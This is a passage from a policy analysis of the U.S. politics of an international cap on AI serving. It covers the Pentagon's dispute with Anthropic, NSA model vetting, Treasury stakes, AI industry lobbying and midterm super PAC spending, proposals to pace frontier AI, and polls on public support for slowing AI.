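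The State Department would lead the negotiations and could gain a lasting role, as it did in nuclear arms control. For now it is helping to build the industry that a cap would restrain, through Pax Silica, a partnership it launched with allied governments in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Its diplomats can't seek a cap while the president opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

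Energy regulators have less at stake. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider taking charge of how loads above 20 MW connect to the transmission grid. State regulators, such as the Ohio commission that approved AEP's tariff, have traditionally handled most of these connections. A cap would make that authority less valuable by slowing the construction of data centers, but it would leave FERC's older duties intact. Inspectors might also want regulators' data on electricity use to check what data centers report.

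### How the Pentagon reacted to Anthropic's limits

The military has already fought one supplier over limits on its use of AI. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both were only contract terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the military used Claude.

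On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from defense work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

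The Pentagon still wanted the technology, and officials kept negotiating after the ban, telling Anthropic "we are very close here". In May the administration defended the designation in court while looking for a way to use Anthropic's Mythos model against cyber threats, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The courts have split because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. On August 27, the district court in California set aside the designation under the narrower law and found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 procurement law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) summarizes the opinions. The majority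 held that the law covers a supplier who could alter a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought it covered only deceptive acts such as sabotage, not restrictions that a company openly writes into its contract.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) expects the full court will probably agree to hear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The designation under the 2018 law stands until then.

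A strict annual cap on AI serving could cut off the Pentagon's AI tools in the middle of a war if the military used up its permits. The risk isn't remote, because the military has confirmed using advanced AI tools in the Iran conflict, according to Fox News. The Pentagon already worries about losing access to AI. After an Anthropic executive asked about Claude's role in a military operation, Under Secretary Emil Michael cited the episode as a reason to fear that the company might shut off its software, according to Bot Mutiny.

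Another objection applies less well to a treaty. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which sided with the government, argues that a supplier can't expect to keep "a private veto over lawful operations". A treaty approved by the Senate is not a private veto, and would itself help determine which operations are lawful. A cap would also limit the amount of computing power, not its purpose, so the Pentagon could keep every current use of AI if it received enough permits.

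### Intelligence agencies and secret limits

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, may already be restricting AI. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them. He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and asked AI companies to pause work that might help break encryption, partly for fear that China could steal the results. The NSA denies slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), and VandeHei names no officials as sources, so the extent of any such control is uncertain.

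If VandeHei is right, at least one security agency, the NSA, accepts limits when it controls them and sees a threat in what a model can do, but that doesn't mean it would support a treaty. Secret vetting lets the NSA choose which models to slow without opening its own data centers to anyone, whereas a treaty would set public rules and might bring in foreign inspectors. But a treaty would also restrict Chinese code-breakers, which the NSA can't do by pressuring American companies.

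Intelligence officials would have unusual influence over ratification. Senators would rely on them to judge whether the United States could detect hidden Chinese data centers, and if they doubted it, outsiders would struggle to rebut them because the evidence is classified. They also have a strong position inside the administration. In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new task force on AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

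### The government's own money

*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is also on the task force. The government has money at stake in chip exports, a chipmaker's shares and, above all, taxes.

In August 2025, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the U.S. government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China. For Nvidia's more powerful H200, the administration switched in January 2026 to a 25% tariff, charged as the chips pass through the United States on their way abroad. Every $10 billion of such sales would bring in $2.5 billion. That is more than the budget of many agencies, but under 0.05% of federal revenue, which exceeds $5 trillion a year.

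The government also agreed in August 2025 to pay $8.9 billion for about 433 million shares in Intel, roughly a tenth of the company. A $10 fall in the share price would cut the holding's value by $4.3 billion. But Intel earns most of its money from ordinary processors, so a cap would threaten it much less than it would threaten Nvidia.

Taxes matter more. In the earlier example of a freeze, Nvidia loses about $90 billion in revenue and $67 billion in gross profit a quarter. At the 21% federal rate, the Treasury would lose up to $14 billion. But since 2025, companies have been able to deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they start using it in the United States. If the largest cloud companies bought $50 billion less equipment, they would lose that much in deductions and owe up to $10.5 billion more in tax. The Treasury's net loss would be about $3.5 billion a quarter, at least at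 first. These figures are rough because Nvidia pays less than the full rate and some of the chips go abroad. A fall in the stock market could cost the Treasury more by reducing taxes on investors' gains.

Auctioning the permits could more than make up for this. In the earlier example of a 20% cut in serving, permits are worth between 9 and 45 cents for each dollar customers spent on AI before the cut. The Treasury might therefore support a cap with an auction and oppose one that gave the permits away.

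### Would the agencies block a cap?

Agencies can't easily fight a treaty that the president wants. The president appoints their leaders, can dismiss them, and would expect them to testify in favor. But senators can ask generals for their own opinions, and officials can leak doubts to the press. The Pentagon fought hard to defeat two restrictions that Anthropic couldn't even enforce, so it would probably resist a cap that let inspectors into its data centers or let a civilian agency decide on its permits.

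Senators could also hear from former officials who disagree with the Pentagon. The Clearinghouse's court record shows that former service secretaries, retired senior officers and former national security officials filed briefs supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. AFPI says it filed the only such brief on the government's side. Defending a company's right to set contract terms is very different from supporting a cap, but the Pentagon couldn't count on everyone with military experience to support it.

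Government agencies would not necessarily block every cap on AI serving. Commerce and Energy would have reasons to help design one, and the security agencies might accept one that limited China and American civilians but not the agencies themselves. A military exemption would be the easiest way to win their consent.

### What a military exemption would cost

Exempting military use might add little to total AI serving at first. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $100 million a year, about 0.15% of the company's annualized sales in the third quarter of 2026. Military use has probably grown since then, and other suppliers also have contracts, but military use could be many times larger than this agreement suggests and still be a small share of all serving.

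Other countries would worry about military sites they couldn't inspect. Suppose a treaty allows the United States 100 units of serving, with 98 for inspected civilian sites and 2 for uninspected military ones. If China can't tell whether the military sites are using 2 units or 20, it has to plan for an American total of 118, and may demand the same margin for itself. Civilian companies would also have an incentive to move work to the exempt sites by doing it under defense contracts.

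A few hidden units make little difference to a cap meant to save electricity or protect jobs, but they could defeat one meant to stop AI from designing more powerful AI, because, as Barnett points out, running an advanced model takes far fewer chips than training one.

Nuclear inspections are an imperfect precedent. Under an agreement in force since 2009, the United States lets international inspectors visit nuclear sites but can exclude activities of direct importance to its national security. Other countries can accept that because they already know the United States has nuclear weapons, and the inspections aren't meant to take them away. An AI treaty would have to restrain the United States itself, so other countries would be conceding much more if they exempted its most secret data centers.

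Satisfying the Pentagon does not guarantee ratification either. American negotiators won exemptions for some military fuel use in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, but the United States never ratified it.

One compromise would be to count military chips without inspecting how they are used. Each country's armed forces could have a fixed quota, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory to confirm that the rest went to declared civilian sites. This would keep the exemption from growing unnoticed, though inspectors would have to rely on each government's own count of the chips its military already had. The Pentagon would probably insist on the right to exceed its quota in wartime, and a rival would then have to trust it not to declare an emergency whenever it wanted more chips.

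## How does the AI industry lobby, and does it work?

AI companies have fought over several proposed laws since early 2025, none of which would have capped serving. They have won more from the president than from Congress, and they have been better at stopping or weakening laws than at passing them. That makes a cap harder to pass, because the companies would only have to stop it. But the companies disagree about regulation, and some of their leaders now ask governments to limit the most advanced AI.

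### Lobbyists, trade groups and access to the president

Companies must disclose what they spend lobbying the federal government. Most of the totals below come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, which wants to reduce the influence of money in politics. Amazon's figure comes from its own *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement*, and Anthropic's from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*.

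| Company | Federal lobbying in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | Up 8% |
| Amazon | $17.73 million | Slightly down |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.62 million | Up 12% |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | Down 2% |
| Nvidia | $4.95 million | Nearly eight times as much |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | Up more than 330% |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | Up about 70% |

The total is about $82 million. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than that on capital projects every hour in the third quarter of 2026, so they could easily afford a much larger campaign against a cap. The figures cover much more than AI, since Meta lobbies on children's online safety and Amazon on transportation. Counting methods also vary, and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) gives Alphabet only $13.1 million.

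Lobbying spending has kept rising in 2026, fastest among the companies that depend most on AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta still led the large technology companies with $5.9 million, as Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Anthropic spent $1.97 million in the second quarter, more than either OpenAI or Nvidia, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

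Many other industries lobby on AI. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, counted 3,570 people who lobbied on AI, data centers or self-driving vehicles at least once in 2025. They were 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses of all kinds, employed 91 of them, more than any single company. The utilities' trade association had 38, and Walmart and the American Hospital Association had 28 each. By Olson's logic, scattered users of AI would hardly organize against a cap, but these business users already have lobbyists in Washington who could lobby on it. These lobbyists wouldn't all take the same side, and most work on many subjects besides AI.

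Company leaders also have direct access to the president. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Oracle's Larry Ellison and the investor Marc Andreessen have received seats on a White House advisory council on AI. Several companies pledged money for President Trump's new White House ballroom. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) suggests that such gifts, along with super PACs, may achieve more than ordinary lobbying, because the White House has largely dictated AI policy. Access to the president matters for a treaty because a president can refuse to negotiate one or to send it to the Senate.

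The industry usually argues in Washington that limits would help China. The AI Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group whose members include Meta, Microsoft, Google and ExxonMobil, promises to "fortify our nation's security in the AI race against China". The argument is a reasonable objection to a law that binds only American companies, but a treaty would bind China too. The companies would then have to argue that China would cheat, or that the United States would give up a lead it could otherwise keep. Senators couldn't easily judge either claim without help from the intelligence agencies.

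### Fights over state laws, chips and New York's RAISE Act

The longest fight has been over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In spring 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies strongly supported the ban. *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes* (Minkin, 2025) reports that eight of them spent $36 million on lobbying in the first half of that year. State attorneys general from both parties objected, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

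The vote makes the Senate look more united than it was. A compromise had collapsed the day before, and once the ban was certain to fail, even its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it. Still, the companies lost badly on a proposal that had already passed the House.

Republican leaders tried again that November, hoping to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, as Quinlan (2025) describes in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Congress left it out. In December, Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that kept them. Issue One counts the order among the industry's biggest wins of the year. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move toward preemption since, according to Broadband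 Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The next attempt at preemption came in June 2026, when the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats attacked the draft almost immediately. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an AI safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Congress had passed no preemption law by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the new Congress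 could adopt a federal standard but doesn't expect the patchwork of state laws to disappear.

The GAIN AI Act divided the industry. The bill would have required companies that wanted to sell advanced AI chips to China and about two dozen other countries to certify that American buyers had been offered the chips first and weren't still waiting for chips they had already ordered. Amazon and Microsoft, which buy enormous numbers of chips, supported the bill, as did Anthropic, while Nvidia opposed it.

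Both sides cited China in their arguments. Supporters wanted American companies to get scarce chips before their Chinese rivals. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argues that the bill would instead help foreign chipmakers, who could see Nvidia's pending deals in the public notices and make competing bids. Amazon and Microsoft fund Brookings, but the article opposes their position.

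Nvidia won when the final defense law omitted the measure, which had been in the Senate's version of the bill but not the House's. That December, Trump also allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* estimates that the earlier restrictions had cost Nvidia $50 billion in sales, about 10,000 times its lobbying budget for the year. Amazon and Microsoft each spent at least twice as much on lobbying as Nvidia did, so money alone doesn't explain the result. Huang had met with Trump several times that year, and the administration had its own reasons to allow the sales, including a share of the revenue.

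New York's RAISE Act shows what concessions companies can win when they can't stop a law. The act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and technology companies and investors pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or change it. She signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Industry pressure probably explains some of the changes, but Hochul also wanted the law to resemble California's.

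In these fights, the companies did worst when they needed Congress to pass something that state officials and much of the public opposed. They did better when they needed negotiators to drop a clause or the president to sign an order. Supporters of a serving cap would need Congress to approve it, so the companies would be stronger against a cap than their failure to win preemption suggests. They might find it easier to weaken the treaty's terms than to defeat the treaty. Even if they couldn't defeat the implementing law, they might still get the law's fines reduced and its strictest clause removed, as happened in New York.

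### The 2026 midterms

The industry's election money came mainly through two networks of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Each network has one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats.

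Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. Fairshake raised a very large fund, spent it against a few critics, and gave money to likely allies in both parties. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes Leading the Future's aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing the legislators who push them.

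Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running in the Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, another state legislator who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future kept one author of AI rules out of Congress, but the winner did not oppose such rules. Bores said afterward that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

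After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. A campaign finance researcher told him that the companies had underestimated how much the public hated data centers and feared automation. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

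Its largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where it supported the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The table below combines results from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, with Stan's figures for the Bores primary.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
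| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Bores; about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million for Graham | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
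| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary; $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost in November |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |

Supporters of regulation lost some of these races too. Public First funded the spending in Alabama, Nebraska and Colorado, and won two of the three races. The Guardrails Alliance, which also wants stronger rules, funded the spending against Buckhout in North Carolina.

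### Why the totals differ

Reports of what the industry spent on the midterms range from $50 million to $250 million, mostly because they count different things. The $250 million figure includes $170 million spent by cryptocurrency companies, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). That leaves about $80 million for AI, which is consistent with the $79 million that White's tracker attributes to AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats.

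Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave political groups more than $180 million. This figure does not measure what the groups spent on those seats.

| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $250 million | Spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs |
| Over $180 million | Gifts from the AI industry to super PACs and nonprofits |
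| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats |
| $50.7 million | Spending by the two largest AI networks in the primaries |
| About $10 million | Leading the Future's general election spending |

Some of the $180 million was still unspent after the election, including just over $20 million at Leading the Future. Anthropic gave another $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the rival network, as Earle (2026) reports in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*. Sledge notes that Anthropic's gifts came with the condition that they could not be used for elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because the same nonprofit gave $3 million to a group that backed Bores, and a restricted gift can free other donors' money for campaigns. Groups also spend money on staff, state races and issue advertisements. Meta set aside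 $65 million for state elections alone.

Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which makes the money harder to trace. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

Smaller differences come from dates and from which groups each count includes. Sledge puts spending on the Bores primary at $21.3 million, and Stan puts it at about $23 million. For South Carolina, Stan gives $4.8 million and White $4.1 million. White also writes that nearly three-quarters of the AI and cryptocurrency industries' combined money went to competitive races, compared with Sledge's 5%, but the combined money includes $64 million that cryptocurrency companies spent on the Ohio Senate race alone. The AI money in the competitive November races that White lists totals a little over $7 million, or about 9% of $79 million, and some of that $7 million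 went to a primary runoff.

### Did the money fail?

Many observers concluded that the AI industry's political spending had failed. Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, and Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

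The results can't show how many votes the money changed. Democrats won Senate seats that year in South Carolina, Kansas, Iowa and Texas, so Graham might well have lost even without any connection to AI. If $4 million in advertising turns a seven-point defeat into a four-point defeat, it has worked, but the race is listed as a failure in the table. In safe seats, a super PAC can spend $100,000 on a candidate who was always going to win and count another victory. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy. Fairshake used it to claim success in about 92% of its races in 2026, although about half of its money had gone to losing candidates.

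Campaign Legal Center argues that money also matters before and after an election, because it influences who can afford to run and which bills the winners support. White's tracker, in *Election results*, shows that in the primaries for seats on the November ballot, AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent 72% of their money on the winning side. But they spent much of that money on favorites, so the percentage is probably a poor measure of their influence. In the Bores race, the side with more AI money lost.

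The fear that this spending creates among legislators is harder to measure. A legislator who saw $8.1 million spent against Bores may decide not to write an AI bill, and no record will show it. With $100 million, a network could run a dozen campaigns of that size. White thinks that the cryptocurrency industry's leverage in Congress came largely from such fear, and that the industry's defeats in November weakened that leverage. The AI networks have even less power to frighten legislators, since they never had a success like Fairshake's in 2024. However, they also spent money on safe seats, and the members of Congress who now hold those seats may be grateful.

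Leading the Future forced candidates to answer questions about preemption, but its attacks also gave AI regulation far more publicity than a state legislator could have bought. Public First spent money in support of Bores, so the AI safety advocate quoted by POGO is wrong that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". A treaty's supporters might also be able to raise large sums.

The 2026 midterms give only a rough idea of what a ratification campaign would look like. Companies would have far more at stake in a binding serving cap than in most of the rules they fought that year. Nvidia alone could lose tens of billions of dollars a quarter under a freeze on chips, so it could reasonably spend many times what all the AI super PACs spent in the midterms. Opponents could also point out that a cap would make voters' own chatbots slower or more expensive, an issue Leading the Future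 didn't have.

### Why AI leaders ask for limits

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to "pace the frontier", that is, to control how fast the most advanced models improve. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, publicly supported him. The call came during an uproar over a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic for fear that AI could escape human control (AFP, *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI*, 2026).

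On September 23, Amodei and Altman asked the UN Security Council for international limits on AI. Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to find ways of verifying what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI". The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied the same day that such worries were no reason to pause development or create new global governance, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

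On November 30, Altman and Brockman made a more specific proposal that AI companies agree on limits to how far models may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were good enough, and everyone would then move to the next. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded a few days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that developers could easily game this measure and that it misses much of what makes models capable. He offered to work on the problem with OpenAI.

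These proposals would slow the development of new models but largely leave sales of existing ones alone. If the first limit were slightly above the best model OpenAI sells today, the company could double its serving next year and again the year after without reaching it. A serving cap might forbid the first doubling. Testing standards could delay the release of a new model, and rules against misuse could end some current sales, but neither would restrict the total computing power a company uses to serve its customers.

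Commercial advantage is one possible explanation for the leaders' position. The estimates by Zhang and colleagues suggested that a developer that holds back new models loses much less of its market if its rivals do the same. Safety rules can also burden small companies more than large ones. "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors", the former diplomat James Andrew Lewis told Earle in a discussion of Anthropic. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) goes further and argues that the largest companies don't need to capture the regulations because they created them.

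The companies would also need the government's authorization to slow down together, because an agreement among competitors to hold back their products could otherwise break antitrust law. Gold reports that AI labs were talking about antitrust in Washington that fall, though they could have had reasons other than a joint slowdown.

But there is good evidence that the concern is sincere. Amodei and Altman both signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, when their companies had much less business to protect. Slowing frontier AI development would also hurt Anthropic, whose plans depend on using AI to improve AI. If Anthropic wanted only to handicap smaller rivals, it could have asked for much milder rules.

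OpenAI's record is more mixed. Altman came to Washington in 2023 to support broad regulation, but by 2025 the company was trying to avoid it, according to Axios. Brockman signed the November proposal after helping to fund Leading the Future, which campaigns for light regulation. These positions can be compatible, since someone can want a few firm limits on superintelligence and very few rules about anything else. But they suggest that OpenAI would resist a treaty that covered its ordinary business.

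AI companies' lobbying probably reflects both sincere concern about AI risk and commercial advantage. Both give a company reasons to accept a shared limit on new models, but commercial advantage also gives most companies a reason to oppose a cap on serving, unless they expect to hold valuable permits. An Anthropic or OpenAI executive might therefore testify for a treaty's limits on training while the company's lobbyists try to remove its limits on serving. Negotiators could most easily win these companies' support by leaving limits on serving out of the treaty.

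## Does the public want limits, and would support survive the cost?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and large majorities want the government to keep it under human control. Their support for a serving cap is much harder to judge, because no published poll seems to have asked whether they would accept paying more for AI, waiting longer for it or losing some of their access. Companies fighting a cap would focus on these drawbacks when talking to their users.

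### How many people want slower AI

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of American adults surveyed thought AI was developing too fast. The share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. It drew them from a panel that NORC recruits at random, which usually represents the country better than volunteers do.

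The interviews began the day after Amodei and Altman spoke at the UN, so the news might have alarmed people temporarily. But Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) shows almost the same share in February. Fox News got a similar result in January when it asked about how AI is used rather than how it is developed.

| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
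|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January 2026 (use of AI) | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

Far fewer people want AI development to stop. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 47% wanted American companies to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Earlier that month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, and that they were optimistic about AI's contribution to science.

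About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. But respondents rated each goal separately, so they never had to choose between them. Most also rated economic growth highly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Slightly less than half rated competition with China highly, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to do so. The industry's argument that limits help China would therefore probably work best on Republicans.

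Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of how President Trump was handling the issue. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, thinks either party could gain by convincing the public that it has the right approach.

Opinion may be starting to divide by party, however. In a YouGov (2026) poll from May 29 to June 1, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of five points. AP-NORC found a 22-point gap in September, after Trump had come out against slowing down. The two pollsters use different samples and wording, which could account for much of the difference. But voters often take their view of an unfamiliar policy from their party's leaders. A treaty that Trump opposed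 would therefore probably lose many of the Republicans who now want slower AI, though one that a Republican president proposed might keep them.

### What people in other countries prefer

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two proposals whose features are assigned at random. If people pick proposals with a certain feature more often, the feature itself must be the reason, because the assignment was random.

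Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave control to either governments or companies, and set either national or international rules. Across the seven countries, people chose safety-first proposals about 56% of the time and innovation-first ones about 44%. The preferences for government over company control and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large.

Support for international rules was weaker in the two countries that matter most for a treaty. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. The Chinese preference for safety was also too small to be statistically significant. Well-educated, high-income people in managerial or professional jobs favored safety less strongly than others did, and legislators tend to come from this group.

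The experiment measured what people want from AI regulation in workplaces, policing and war, but not what they would give up for it, because no proposal had a price.

### The costs that pollsters have mentioned

A few pollsters have attached a cost to caution, and support has stayed high.

| Poll | Cost that the question mentioned | Chose caution |
|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Later breakthroughs | 77% |
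| Fox News, December 2025 | Less speed to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Slower AI development | 86% |

Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) describes a choice between building AI slowly to get it right and building it quickly despite mistakes. Tying speed to mistakes made caution easy to choose. The Fox News question set managing risk against competing with China, which is closer to the choice a treaty would pose, although it left out that China would accept limits too. In the Quinnipiac poll, people supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but anyone who already thinks AI is moving too fast would hardly mind a slowdown.

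People would notice a serving cap through higher prices or worse service. If the price of AI rose by 56%, as in the earlier example of a 20% cut, a $20 monthly chatbot subscription would rise to $31.20. Most users pay nothing, so a company would have to ration their use in some other way, perhaps by allowing fewer questions, giving slower answers or showing more advertisements. Even a cap that only stopped growth would feel like a cut if more people kept signing up, because twice as many users sharing the same capacity would each get half as much.

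Climate polls show that even a small personal cost can quickly reduce support. In November 2018, AP-NORC asked Americans about adding a monthly fee to their electricity bills to fight climate change. A $1 fee was supported by 57%, but 68% opposed a $10 fee, which is about as much as the chatbot subscriber would lose. The comparison isn't exact, because everyone pays for electricity and many people could avoid paying for AI. Still, a climate poll that didn't mention the price would have greatly overestimated support for the $10 fee.

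### How the alternatives change the answer

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that support for banning a local data center depended on the alternative. When the alternative was a data center under no AI-specific rules, 57% preferred the ban. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was a data center with safeguards, which 47% preferred.

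A ban on AI systems more powerful than today's had the same weakness. Voters preferred a temporary ban to no rules by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to an outright ban by 66% to 21%. The standards option promised to prevent AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, so respondents may have felt it offered the benefits of a ban without its drawbacks.

Much of the apparent conflict between polls on a pause comes from the answer options they offer. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. In the Quinnipiac poll a year later, which also offered slowing down as an option, only 30% chose to stop.

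Opponents of a serving cap would almost certainly offer Congress such a middle option. A company could support mandatory tests and incident reports, then argue that these make a cap unnecessary. Supporters could answer that testing a model doesn't limit how many copies of it run, but that answer is harder to put in an advertisement than a slogan like "test it, don't ration it."

### How many people would notice a cap

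AI use has spread so fast that a cap would affect much of the electorate. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) gives these figures for American adults in 2025.

| How often people used AI | April 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily in personal life | 14% | 21% |
| Never in personal life | 51% | 38% |
| Daily at work | 15% | 23% |
| Never at work | 58% | 45% |

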